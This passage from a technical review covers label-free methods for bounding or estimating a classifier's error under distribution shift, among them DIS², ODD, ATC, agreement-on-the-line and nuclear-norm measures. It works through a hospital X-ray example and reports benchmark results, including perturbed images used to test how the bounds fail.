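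The choice of critic class determines the target labelings for which the bound holds. Suppose again that source brightness ranges over [0, 1], target brightness ranges over [1, 2], and the network correctly labels source X-rays diseased above 0.31. If the critics are thresholds, the one with the largest discrepancy is at 2. It disagrees with the network on all of the target and 69% of the source, a discrepancy of 0.31, so the limit on target error is 31%. That limit holds if all the target patients are diseased, but fails if they are all healthy, because the network is then wrong on every target patient. If the critics can also be intervals, the rule "diseased between 0.31 and 1" has a discrepancy of 1, and the limit becomes 100%, which holds in both cases.

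Rosenfeld and Garg defend simple critics by arguing that if every reasonably simple labeling rule that roughly fits the source labels implies a low target error, then a low error is more likely than a very complex true rule. But the true labels break the bound if they produce a larger discrepancy than the best critic the hospital has found, even if they aren't the worst possible labels.

### Training and evaluating the critic

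The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the labels that the trained network predicts for the source and target inputs.
2. On one part of the data, train a linear critic to reproduce those predictions on the source and avoid them on the target.
3. Repeat this from several random starts, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add up the network's error on held-out source data, the critic's discrepancy on held-out data and a term for sampling error.

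To learn to agree with the network, the critic minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the network's label. Training it to disagree is harder when there are more than two labels. Reversing the sign of the cross-entropy gives ln p, which has no lower limit. The critic could make its total loss arbitrarily low by pushing p towards 0 on a single target image, while agreeing with the network on all the others.

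Rosenfeld and Garg designed a loss without this flaw. If y is the network's label, K the number of labels and s the critic's scores, it is

$$\ell_{\text{dis}}=\frac1{\ln 2}\ln\Big(1+\exp\Big(s_y-\frac1{K-1}\sum_{c\ne y}s_c\Big)\Big)$$

This loss is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the critic agrees with the network, because s_y is then the highest score and so at least the average of the others. The loss is also convex, so a linear critic can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. In tests, training with it produced much larger discrepancies than the reversed cross-entropy did, and slightly larger ones on average than a loss that Pagliardini and colleagues had used to train diverse ensembles.

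The last step needs no uniform convergence, because training has already fixed the critic. Each held-out source example adds 1/n_S to the estimate if only the network is wrong in the relevant sense (it mislabels the input and the critic agrees with it), subtracts 1/n_S if the critic departs from a correct network, and otherwise adds nothing. Each target example adds 1/n_T if the two disagree. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of such bounded, independent terms strays from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

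$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\hat\varepsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln\frac1\delta}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

With 10,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.034. At the sample sizes and δ that gave the fixed-classifier discrepancy a sampling term of about 15, it is 0.012. The term is still large when the target sample is small, reaching 0.19 with 10,000 source examples and 68 target examples.

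The bound remains valid when the critic is chosen on the same held-out data, provided the candidate with the largest true discrepancy satisfies the assumption. That candidate doesn't depend on the held-out sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The chosen critic's measured discrepancy is at least as large as that candidate's, so the bound also holds when computed with the chosen critic.

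### Results on 11 image datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image datasets, with shifts such as blurred or frosted images, later satellite photographs, drawings instead of photographs, and new subtypes of familiar objects. One dataset, Camelyon17, is close to the second hospital's problem, with tissue images from three hospitals as the source and images from two others as the targets.

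They trained some networks on source data alone and others with four adaptation methods that also use unlabeled target data. Two of these methods, DANN and the related CDAN, are domain-adversarial. All the bounds below use δ = 0.01, except those that omit the sample term.

| Critic's input | Domain-adversarial training | Coverage | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | No | 1.00 | 0.28 |
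| Logits | No | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Logits, no sample term | No | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Features | Yes | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Logits | Yes | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Logits, no sample term | Yes | 0.42 | 0.06 |

When coverage is 1.00, the mean absolute error is the average amount by which the limit exceeds the true error. If a network trained without domain-adversarial training has a target error of 20%, adding that average gives a limit of 48% for a critic using features and about 35% for one using logits. Both limits are informative on a task with ten labels, but 48% is barely better than guessing on a task with two. In the same tests, estimators without a guarantee had mean absolute errors as low as 0.067, but no more than 30% of any estimator's predictions were high enough to cover the true error.

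The unrounded logit coverage of 0.9889 is consistent with one miss in 90 cases, and in that case the bound was only 0.1 percentage points too low. This is a good record, but even zero misses in 90 independent cases would be compatible with a failure rate of 3%. These cases also aren't independent, because the same shifts recur with different training methods.

Logits give tighter bounds than features because they give the critic less freedom. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried restricting the critic to the directions in which the features vary most. Keeping fewer directions lowered the bounds until many fell below the true error. This problem could be partly detected during training, because a critic with enough freedom quickly reached its highest agreement with the network on source data, while an overly restricted one got there slowly and unevenly.

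The score is a critic's highest agreement divided by the total distance that agreement moved, up or down, to reach it, starting from zero. A critic whose agreement goes from 0.60 to 0.80 to 0.95 scores 1, while one whose agreement goes through 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.69. The score was roughly linearly related to the gap between the bound and the true error, and computing it requires no target labels. A user could therefore choose how much reliability to give up for a tighter bound, although the relation is too loose to certify any single bound.

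### Why domain-adversarial training causes failures

Any critic with a large discrepancy yields a good domain classifier, one that predicts "source" when the critic agrees with the network and "target" when it disagrees. With equal numbers of inputs from each domain, the formula behind proxy A-distance gives this classifier an accuracy of (1 + Δ(h, h′))/2. If no available domain classifier exceeds 60% accuracy on features trained with DANN, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.2. DANN training does not limit the true labels' discrepancy in the same way, because the labels depend on the original image and not only on the features. In the earlier example where an encoder matched source inputs to target inputs with opposite labels, the critic's discrepancy would be 0 and the true labels' discrepancy would be 1.

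Rosenfeld and Garg infer this weakness from the assumption itself, and the results are consistent with it. With domain-adversarial features, the share of logit-based bounds that held fell to 75%, and those that failed were about 5 percentage points too low on average. Bounds from critics that used the full features still held in every case, presumably because those features retained information about the domain that the logits had lost.

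### Check models that should do well on the target

Chuang and colleagues had earlier estimated target error from disagreement with models adapted to the target. They call these check models. For any set P of them, the triangle inequality gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\sup_{h'\in P}\varepsilon_T(h,h')+\inf_{h'\in P}\varepsilon_T(h')$$

The first term is the largest disagreement between the network and any check model, which we can measure on unlabeled target data. The second is the target error of the best check model, which we can't measure without labels. If the network disagrees with one check model on 25% of the target data and with the others less often, and the best check model is wrong on 5%, the limit on the network's target error is 30%. A larger set may contain a better check model, but it may also contain models that disagree with the network needlessly, which can raise the first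 term.

Chuang and colleagues also show that the largest disagreement differs from the network's true error by at most the target error of the worst check model. They therefore choose check models that fit the source labels and whose features look alike in both domains, and assume, not always correctly, that these do well on the target. In their two-dimensional example, a flexible encoder can match the two domains perfectly and get every target label wrong, whereas a linear encoder gives a small error. On digit images, the number of encoder layers affected target error much more than the number of layers in the label classifier.

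DIS² doesn't require the critic to do well on the target, so it avoids the problem of finding good check models without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg also raise practical objections to the earlier method: it has many settings to tune, its computation doesn't scale to modern networks, and it uses the reversed cross-entropy to train for disagreement.

### What has the theorem proved?

The assumption of DIS² is equivalent to its conclusion. The target error is exactly ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*), so it is at most ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′) if and only if Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′). Rosenfeld and Garg note this equivalence, up to the sample term. They prove that held-out data can accurately estimate ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′), but whether this sum is large enough to bound the target error remains an empirical question.

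Rosenfeld and Garg argue that every method without target labels needs some assumption, and that most accuracy estimators leave theirs unstated. They say that users can judge when a simple, explicit assumption is likely to fail, as they themselves did for domain-adversarial training. I think this is a good reason to prefer DIS² to an opaque estimator, but the result still isn't a guarantee for the second hospital, because it can't check the assumption on its own data.

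Someone with target labels can check it afterwards. If the assumption is false, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured target error is higher than

$$\hat\varepsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')-\sqrt{\frac{2(n_S+n_T)\ln\frac1\delta}{n_Sn_T}}$$

A measured error at or below this value therefore shows that the assumption holds, unless the sample was very unlucky. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test with δ = 10⁻⁶ to shifts with at least 500 target examples, excluding domain-adversarial networks. The assumption passed the test in 55.7% of cases with features and 25.7% with logits.

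The other cases are undecided, and the test is strict. With 10,000 source and 500 target examples, a bound passes only if the measured error is at least 24 percentage points below the sum of source error and discrepancy. With 10,000 of each, a gap of 7.4 points is enough. A tight bound can't pass with a small sample, even if the assumption is true.

The results without the sample term make me suspect that the assumption fails on some shifts. Logit coverage dropped from 0.99 to 0.76, and the false limits were 7 percentage points too low on average. Sampling error could produce misses that large with 68 target images, but is unlikely to with several thousand. The sample term may instead be making up for critics that underestimated the true discrepancy. If so, coverage would get worse with larger samples, because the term would shrink and the shortfall would remain. Rosenfeld and Garg expect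 the opposite, since they attribute violations to sampling error. Repeating the tests with much larger target samples would show which explanation is right.

### Discounting disagreement where the domains overlap

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) try to tighten the bounds. They argue that the critic's two training goals conflict where source and target overlap, because it has to agree with the network on source inputs and disagree with it on very similar target inputs. They consider this disagreement unnecessary, because the network has already learned from many labeled examples in that region.

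Their overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) counts only disagreement outside the overlap, which they define as the inputs where both densities exceed a chosen value. This requires a further assumption: inside the overlap, the network's errors take up no larger a share of the target than of the source. The critic then only has to match the true labels' discrepancy outside the overlap. (For the more general case, they put the joint error λ back into the DIS² bound, but set it to 0 for the calculations by assuming a single true rule.)

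In practice, they train a domain classifier and multiply each target example's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that it comes from the target. Target examples that look like source data therefore have little influence, and the critic tends to agree with the network on them. The source part of the loss is unchanged.

Mishra and Liu first tested this on 4,000 artificial datasets of points in the plane. As the overlap grew, the DIS² critics began to disagree with the network even on source data, while the ODD critics did not. For both kinds of critic, almost all of the measured discrepancy came from outside the overlap. ODD's limits were therefore lower because its critics were milder, not because it left out part of the same critic's disagreement.

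They then repeated the image experiments with both methods. Without domain-adversarial training, the results were:

| Critic's input | Method | Coverage | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | DIS² | 1.00 | 0.284 |
| Features | ODD | 0.99 | 0.254 |
| Logits | DIS² | 0.99 | 0.153 |
| Logits | ODD | 0.93 | 0.119 |

With logits, the bounds came 3.4 percentage points closer to the true error on average, but the violation rate rose to 6.6%, above the 1% allowed by δ = 0.01. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. Where ODD failed and DIS² didn't, the ODD bound was only about 2.5 points too low on average.

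The extra assumption can also fail when the overlap is known perfectly. In an earlier example, the network was wrong on only one kind of X-ray, which made up 1% of the source and 10% of the target. If that kind belongs to the overlap, the network's errors there make up a larger share of the target than of the source. If the critic finds no discrepancy elsewhere, the ODD limit is 1%, but the true error is 10%.

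### Does the loss find the strongest critic?

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) instead look for stronger critics in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*. A training loss is consistent if, with unlimited data and unrestricted critics, minimizing the loss also maximizes the discrepancy. They prove that the DIS² loss is not consistent when there are more than two labels.

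We can see the problem at a single input. Let r be the source density divided by the target density there. Disagreeing with the network raises the discrepancy whenever r is below 1. Suppose the critic gives the network's label a score of s and every other label a score of 0. Per unit of target density, and without the constant 1/ln 2, the loss is

$$r\ln\big(1+(K-1)e^{-s}\big)+\ln\big(1+e^{s}\big)$$

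Its slope at s = 0 is 1/2 − r(K − 1)/K. When r exceeds K/(2K − 2), this slope is negative and the minimum is at a positive s, where the critic agrees with the network. This threshold is 1 for two labels, 0.56 for ten and close to 0.5 for very many. With ten labels, the critic therefore wrongly agrees with the network wherever the source density is between 56% and 100% of the target density.

Suppose a network sorts X-rays into ten findings and is wrong only on one kind of X-ray, which makes up 6% of the source and 10% of the target. The source-to-target density ratio is 0.6 for that kind and slightly above 1 for all others. The strongest critic disagrees with the network only on that kind, so its discrepancy is 4 percentage points. Adding this to the 6% source error gives a limit of 10%, which equals the true target error. The critic with the lowest DIS² loss agrees with the network everywhere,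 so its limit is 6%, which is below the true error even with unlimited data.

Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −ln(1 − p) for target examples, where p is again the probability that the critic gives to the network's label. Combined with cross-entropy on the source, this loss is minimized at p = r/(1 + r), which is below 1/2 exactly when r is below 1. They conclude that the loss is consistent for any number of labels.

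I think the proof has a gap when there are more than two labels. Marchant and colleagues assume that the most probable label has a probability above 1/2, which is guaranteed only with two labels. In the example, the best probability for the critic to give the network's label is 0.375. If the other 0.625 all goes to one label, the critic disagrees with the network. If it is spread evenly over nine labels, each gets about 0.07 and the critic still chooses the network's label. The loss is the same in both cases, so the new loss allows the critic to disagree where the old one prevents it, but doesn't ensure that it does. One repair would be to have the critic answer with its second choice whenever its first choice is the network's label with a probability below 1/2.

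The experiments don't depend on that proof. Marchant and colleagues reran the DIS² tests on 130 combinations of shift and model, with critics that use logits. The new loss produced a larger discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of them. Since the old loss produced the larger discrepancy in some cases, a careful user could train critics with both losses and keep the critic with the larger held-out discrepancy.

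### Do the reported violation rates conflict?

Rosenfeld and Garg reported that the error exceeded the DIS² bound no more often than δ allows, across a range of values of δ. Marchant and colleagues found that the bound failed more often than δ allows when δ was small, with both losses, although the new loss did better for most values of δ.

The two results probably cover different networks. The 2023 claim excludes DANN and CDAN. The 130 combinations from 2025 include all five training methods, and it is unclear from the description of the violation rates whether any methods were excluded. Domain-adversarial networks alone had 13 violations with the old loss and 6 with the new one. These are 10% and 4.6% of 130, so including those networks would be enough to explain violation rates above δ = 0.01.

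If this explanation is right, the calibration claim still holds for the other training methods, but only on those benchmarks. The 90 or so cases are also too few to test very small δ well. At δ = 0.001, Rosenfeld and Garg found no violations with logits, and the mean absolute error rose from 0.150 to 0.174. Testing an allowed violation rate of one in a thousand would take thousands of shifts.

### Milder or stronger critics?

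On inputs where the target density is somewhat above the source density, ODD pushes the critic toward agreement, while the new loss pushes it toward disagreement. With equal sample sizes, ODD with a perfect domain classifier would multiply the disagreement loss by 1/(1 + r), where r is the density ratio. By the slope given earlier, the critic would then start to agree at a ratio of 0.40 instead of 0.56 for ten labels, and at 0.62 instead of the correct value of 1 for two labels.

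Each paper can still report an improvement because they measure different things. Mishra and Liu count a smaller gap between the bound and the true error as progress. Marchant and colleagues count a larger discrepancy as progress, since the bound needs the maximum over the critics. By raising the bound, a stronger critic can make an invalid bound valid but never a valid one invalid, though it can also make a valid bound too loose to be useful.

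Marchant and colleagues suggest that inconsistent losses may explain the unstable training that Mishra and Liu describe. That can't be the whole explanation, because the artificial datasets had only two labels, and with two labels the old and new losses are identical.

For a hospital that needs an upper limit, I would choose the stronger critic, because ODD is tighter only by making an assumption that fails in cases like the ten-finding example. Where the domains overlap, importance weights use the source labels more directly. In that example, weighting the 6% source error by 10/6 gives the true target error of 10%. The hospital would have to estimate the weights well, and it could keep the critic for inputs that the source doesn't cover.

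### Target images chosen to break the bound

The argument for DIS² relies on the assumption that nobody chose the target to defeat the network. Marchant and colleagues tested violations of this assumption by making small changes to target images that raised the network's error while keeping the critic's disagreement low. They did this on eight datasets, for networks trained on source data alone, and changed no pixel value by more than 4/255 of its range. They attacked 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the images.

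As the attacked share grew, the limits fell below the true error more often. The new loss had the fewest violations at every level. It also found the largest discrepancy of three losses in 87.5% of cases without an attack, and in every case when half of the images were attacked. Some individual results show both the benefit and the cost of stronger critics:

| Target | Images attacked | True error | Limit, 2023 loss | Limit, new loss |
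|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | 0% | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.287 |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | 50% | 0.357 | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 0% | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.567 |
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 50% | 0.357 | 0.270 | 0.519 |
| CIFAR-100 with altered contrast | 0% | 0.330 | 0.942 | 1.000 |

On the frosted images, only the new loss gives a valid bound after the attack, but without an attack its bound is more than three times the true error. On the newly collected images, both bounds fail under attack. On CIFAR-100, the old bound was almost vacuous and the new one is completely vacuous. Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once, so they warn against comparing single pairs. The table shows that such failures occur, but not how common they are.

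### Text and other data

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Mishra and Liu ran one test on text, using CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. They used comments tagged as mentioning Black identity as the target and other comments as the source. Half the comments in each were toxic. The classifier was a linear model on features from BERT, a 2018 language model.

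The classifier's accuracy was about 75% on the source and 65% on the target. DIS² guaranteed a target accuracy of about 58% and ODD about 63%, so under the assumptions of either method, the classifier did better than a coin flip. However, ODD's guarantee was only about two points below the true accuracy. With about 9,000 validation comments per domain, the sample term at δ = 0.01 is 0.036. If the published figure includes this term, ODD without it would have predicted a target accuracy between 66% and 67%, slightly above the true one.

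Marchant and colleagues used critics on tabular heart-disease records, but to detect harmful shifts and not to bound an error rate.

None of these experiments involves a language model that writes free text. Mishra and Liu leave large language models to future work, which they say would need definitions of disagreement and overlap that go beyond classification. One difficulty is that the identity behind DIS² requires each input to have one correct label, so that error is the same as disagreement with the true rule. Two differently worded answers to a question can both be correct, so a critic could disagree with a model on every answer even if the model made no errors.

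## How reliable are accuracy estimates that carry no guarantee?

Even in its tighter form, the DIS² bound is on average about 15 percentage points away from the true error, nearly always above it. Several other methods predict the target accuracy itself, rather than a bound, from the network's outputs on unlabeled target data. Their predictions are closer to the truth on average, but most of them overestimate accuracy.

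### Confidence as a stand-in for accuracy

A network converts its scores into a probability for each label, and its confidence on an input is the highest of these probabilities. Suppose the network misclassifies two of ten source X-rays that the first hospital held out of training, and the second hospital runs it on ten unlabeled X-rays of its own:

| | Network's confidence on each X-ray |
|---|---|
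| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 |
| Target | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.68, 0.64, 0.58, 0.52 |

The simplest method, average confidence, uses the network's mean confidence on the target as the estimate of its accuracy. The mean here is 0.771, so the estimated error is 23%. This is correct only if the network's mean confidence on the target equals its accuracy there, which is a weak form of calibration. People usually calibrate a network by temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by one number chosen on source data. But a network calibrated on the source is often overconfident on other data.

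Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates target accuracy by subtracting the drop in mean confidence from the source accuracy. Here the source accuracy is 0.80, and mean confidence falls from 0.858 on the source to 0.771 on the target. The estimated target accuracy is therefore 0.80 − (0.858 − 0.771) = 0.713, which corresponds to an error rate of about 29%. The method allows for overconfidence but assumes the network is equally overconfident on source and target.

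Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replace the mean with a count. Their average thresholded confidence (ATC) works in two steps:

1. Choose a threshold so that the share of source inputs with confidence below it equals the source error.
2. Take the share of target inputs below the same threshold as the target error.

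Two source X-rays fall below a threshold of 0.70, matching the network's two mistakes on the source. Four of the ten target X-rays also fall below it, so the estimated error is 40%. Any threshold between 0.65 and 0.80 fits the source equally well, and the estimate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Thousands of source images would narrow the choice of threshold considerably. The two source X-rays below the threshold don't have to be the two that the network got wrong. The threshold is chosen so that the totals match on the source, and the method assumes that they also match on the target.

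### When a fixed threshold works

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy exactly in a simple model where the network relies on a misleading cue. In a version with round numbers, each X-ray contains a disease signal whose strength varies evenly between 0 and 10. The network adds 2 when a scanner mark points to the correct label and subtracts 2 when it points to the wrong one. The network errs when the total is negative, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero.

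When the mark is misleading, the network errs on signals below 2, which make up 20% of those X-rays. Totals between −1 and 1 also make up 20% of them. When the mark is helpful, the total is always at least 2 and the network is right. So if the threshold is set at the confidence for a total of 1, the number of X-rays below it always equals the number of errors. If the share of misleading marks rises from 10% at the first hospital to 60% at the second, the actual and estimated error both rise from 2% to 12%.

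The threshold fails if the signal is weaker at the second hospital, say between 0 and 2.5. The network then errs on 80% of X-rays with a misleading mark, but only 60% of those X-rays are below the threshold. If 60% of all X-rays have misleading marks, the true error is 48%, but ATC predicts 36%. Garg and colleagues warn of this case too, noting that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the range of the signal shrinks on the target.

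### Matching the label proportions

A network might confidently label almost every target X-ray diseased. Average confidence would not reveal this, because it is computed from each X-ray separately. Confidence optimal transport, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023, assigns labels to the target inputs in the same overall proportions as in the source data. For each input, it takes 1 minus the probability that the network gives the assigned label. The estimated error is the average of these values under the assignment that makes that average lowest.

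Suppose half the source patients are diseased and the network labels seven of the ten target X-rays diseased. To match the source proportion, two of the seven labels must change to healthy. Changing the two least confident labels, at 0.52 and 0.58, adds the least to the estimated error, raising it from 22.9% to 24.9%. If the network had been 95% confident about all seven, changing two would have added 18 percentage points.

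The estimated error is never lower than the one from average confidence, since average confidence gives every input its most probable label. But the method assumes that the target has the same label proportions as the source. If 70% of the second hospital's patients really are diseased, no correction is needed, and raising the estimated error makes it less accurate.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, use much the same construction for networks that separate radar targets from background clutter. They relate how much average confidence overestimates accuracy to the gap between predicted and true label proportions. On measured radar data, their estimates were consistently more accurate than those of other label-free methods.

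### Agreement between networks

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use a collection of networks. Miller and colleagues had earlier plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for many models and often found a nearly straight line, so that

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+b$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Finding a and b this way takes target labels. Baek and colleagues noticed that the rate at which two networks agree often follows nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. They therefore fit a and b to the agreement rates of all pairs, and then put each network's source accuracy into the formula.

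On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement rates give a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network with 95% source accuracy, these values predict a target accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 87.4% from the line fitted to the true accuracies.

A refined version also uses the agreement of the particular networks. For any two networks, it sets

$$\frac{t_1+t_2}{2}=g_T+a\Big(\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}-g_S\Big)$$

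where t and s are the networks' target and source accuracies and g_T and g_S their agreement on target and source, all after applying Φ⁻¹. Only t₁ and t₂ are unknown. With three or more networks there are enough pairs to solve for every t. The networks can even be snapshots from a single training run, which gave mean errors of 2.2 percentage points on newly collected CIFAR-10 images and 3.6 on newly collected ImageNet images.

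With independently trained networks, the refined version was off by 1.1 percentage points on one set of newly collected CIFAR-10 images and by 1.5 on the foggy images. It was off by 5.5 on the Camelyon17 tissue images, where the plotted points for both accuracy and agreement were widely scattered.

A user can see such scatter without labels, and Baek and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage over the other methods. But the check tests only whether agreement is linear, and the method also assumes that the agreement line matches the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected version of CIFAR-10, agreement was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.996), but the two lines differed slightly. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on it and the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. Baek and colleagues write in their introduction that errors are at most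 2 points where agreement is linear, but they report an error of 3.9 points for this dataset.

### Why outputs can't confirm the conditions

None of these estimates uses target labels, so each gives the same value in both worlds of the earlier example, whether the target patients are all diseased or all healthy. Garg and colleagues prove that we can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if our assumptions about the shift also determine the probability of each label given each target input.

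Two ordinary assumptions can give different accuracy estimates. Suppose half the source patients are diseased, and X-rays are bright for 90% of diseased and 30% of healthy patients. A network that labels bright X-rays as diseased and the rest as healthy has a source error of 20%. At the second hospital, 78% of X-rays are bright.

Under covariate shift, a quarter of the bright X-rays still come from healthy patients and an eighth of the dark ones from diseased patients, so the target error is 22%. But the target could also have more bright X-rays because more patients are diseased, with the X-rays in each class looking the same as before. In that case, 80% of the target patients are diseased and the error is 14%. The source data and target inputs are identical in both cases, so no estimator that relies on them can be right in both.

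### Small errors in the wrong direction

Rosenfeld and Garg compared four of the estimators on the same 11 image datasets that they used for DIS². The results for networks without domain-adversarial training were:

| Estimator | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average shortfall when too optimistic | Average excess otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 0.12 | 0.118 | 0.017 |
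| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 0.17 | 0.122 | 0.016 |
| ATC | 0.067 | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 0.26 | 0.085 | 0.022 |

Coverage is the share of shifts on which the true error did not exceed the predicted error. (The last column follows by arithmetic from the other three.)

An estimator can have both low average error and low coverage, because coverage depends only on the direction of each mistake, which mean absolute error ignores. An estimator that always overestimates accuracy by half a percentage point has a tiny average error but zero coverage. Even an excellent estimator, whose small errors are too high as often as too low, covers only about half of the shifts. These methods were never designed to reach 100% coverage, so it would be unfair to criticize them for falling short of it.

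ATC underestimated the error in 70% of cases, by 8.4 percentage points on average. In the rest, it overestimated the error by only 2.7 points on average, so overall its predictions were about 5 points too low. The gap between predicted and true error tended to grow as the true error rose, so the estimates were worst under large shifts.

Garg and colleagues found large gaps between estimated and true accuracy when the target data had the same classes as the training data but included new subtypes of them. On one dataset, Living-17, ATC's mean error was 4.2 points for shifts with familiar subtypes and 11.4 with new ones. Average confidence had a mean error of 26 points on the new subtypes. The estimates could be similarly wrong at a hospital whose patients have forms of a disease absent from the training data.

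### Adding a safety margin

If the estimates are usually too optimistic, a user could raise all the predicted errors by a fixed margin. To test this, Rosenfeld and Garg set aside one dataset at a time and applied to it the margin that would have given the desired coverage on the other ten.

| Method | Desired coverage | Actual coverage | Mean absolute error | Average shortfall when too optimistic |
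|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC with margin | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.117 | 0.072 |
| ATC with margin | 0.95 | 0.944 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| ATC with margin | 0.99 | 0.978 | 0.309 | 0.127 |
| Optimal transport with margin | 0.90 | 0.878 | 0.115 | 0.049 |
| Optimal transport with margin | 0.95 | 0.944 | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| Optimal transport with margin | 0.99 | 0.956 | 0.232 | 0.048 |
| DIS² (logits) | – | 0.989 | 0.150 | 0.001 |

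Rosenfeld and Garg conclude in their main text that the adjusted estimators have higher average errors than DIS². But in their detailed figures, the two best estimators have the same or lower average error than DIS² at 90% and 95%.

The main argument for DIS² is that it avoids rare, large misses. At a desired coverage of 95%, both adjusted estimators still missed about five shifts in 90, typically by 6 to 9 points, while DIS² missed only one, narrowly. Raising the desired coverage to 99% made the adjusted estimates very loose, and they still didn't reach it. Multiplying the predictions by a constant, instead of adding a constant, worked about as well for ATC at 95% and less well for optimal transport.

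A margin also has to come from labeled examples of other shifts, which may not resemble the new one. Garg and colleagues tried a similar correction on Living-17, fitting a line between the difference-of-confidences estimate and true accuracy on shifts with familiar subtypes. On new subtypes, the correction reduced the mean error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still higher than ATC's 10.2 points without any fitting.

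### Confidence and dispersity

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 measures computed from a network's output probabilities. Dispersity is how evenly the predictions spread over the labels. It is low when a network assigns almost all inputs to a few labels, which often happens under shift.

The measure that did best overall was the nuclear norm, which combines confidence and dispersity. We arrange the output probabilities in a matrix P, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k labels, add up its singular values and rescale:

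$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

With ten labels and many inputs, the value is 1 if the network is certain about every input and predicts all labels equally often. It drops to 0.32 if the network is certain but always predicts the same label, and to 0.10 if it gives every label a probability of 10% on every input. Average confidence is 1 in the first two cases.

Deng and colleagues first tested how well each measure tracks the accuracy of one model across many test sets, most of them made up of artificially corrupted images. They then used the measures to rank different models on a single test set.

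| Test | Average confidence | ATC | Optimal transport | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, many test sets (R²) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Many models, one test set (rank correlation) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 45 models on Camelyon17 (rank correlation) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The last row matters most for the second hospital, and in that row the two measures based only on confidence were nearly useless for choosing a model. But on ImageNet variants, ATC ranked models slightly better than the nuclear norm did.

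A high correlation doesn't mean that the measure equals the accuracy. To turn a nuclear norm of 0.8 into an accuracy, the hospital would have to fit a line from the norm to accuracy on labeled data, such as blurred or darkened copies of its source X-rays.

Rare classes in medical data are another problem. If 5% of patients have the disease, even a network that classifies every patient correctly and with full certainty scores only 0.85. In tests with unequal class sizes, the measures that combine confidence and dispersity became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences remained reliable.

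The comparison also includes two versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies images by matching them with descriptions. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the nuclear norm predicted their accuracy with R² of 0.99 and 0.96, and ATC with R² of 0.96 and 0.98. Garg and colleagues had tested ATC on text classifiers built from DistilBERT, a small language model. ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points for Amazon reviews and 7.1 for toxic comments, compared with 2.4 and 11.0 for average confidence. All of these models choose from a fixed list of labels. For a model that writes free text, the estimators would first need a probability that a whole answer is correct.

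### When the data are broken as well as different

A deployed model's inputs can change because the population changes or because the data is recorded incorrectly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Customers may become less active, which makes them more likely to cancel. A failed database join may also record active customers as inactive, although their behavior hasn't changed. In both cases, the model's inputs show a drop in activity.

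Two estimators of the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, each did better under a different change in the data. Importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift, was off by 0.01 when customers really became less active, but by 0.16 after a failed join. The other estimator pairs each new record with a labeled old one and assumes that the labels carry over. It was off by 0.05 after the failed join and by 0.41 when behavior changed. With both changes together, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and the other estimator by 0.36.

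One method uses the system's logs to identify which fields have broken. It damages the same fields in old, labeled records, then reweights those records to match the current population on the fields that still work. On 12 public tabular datasets with missing fields, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. But the faults were simulated, and the main experiments assumed exact knowledge of which ones had occurred.

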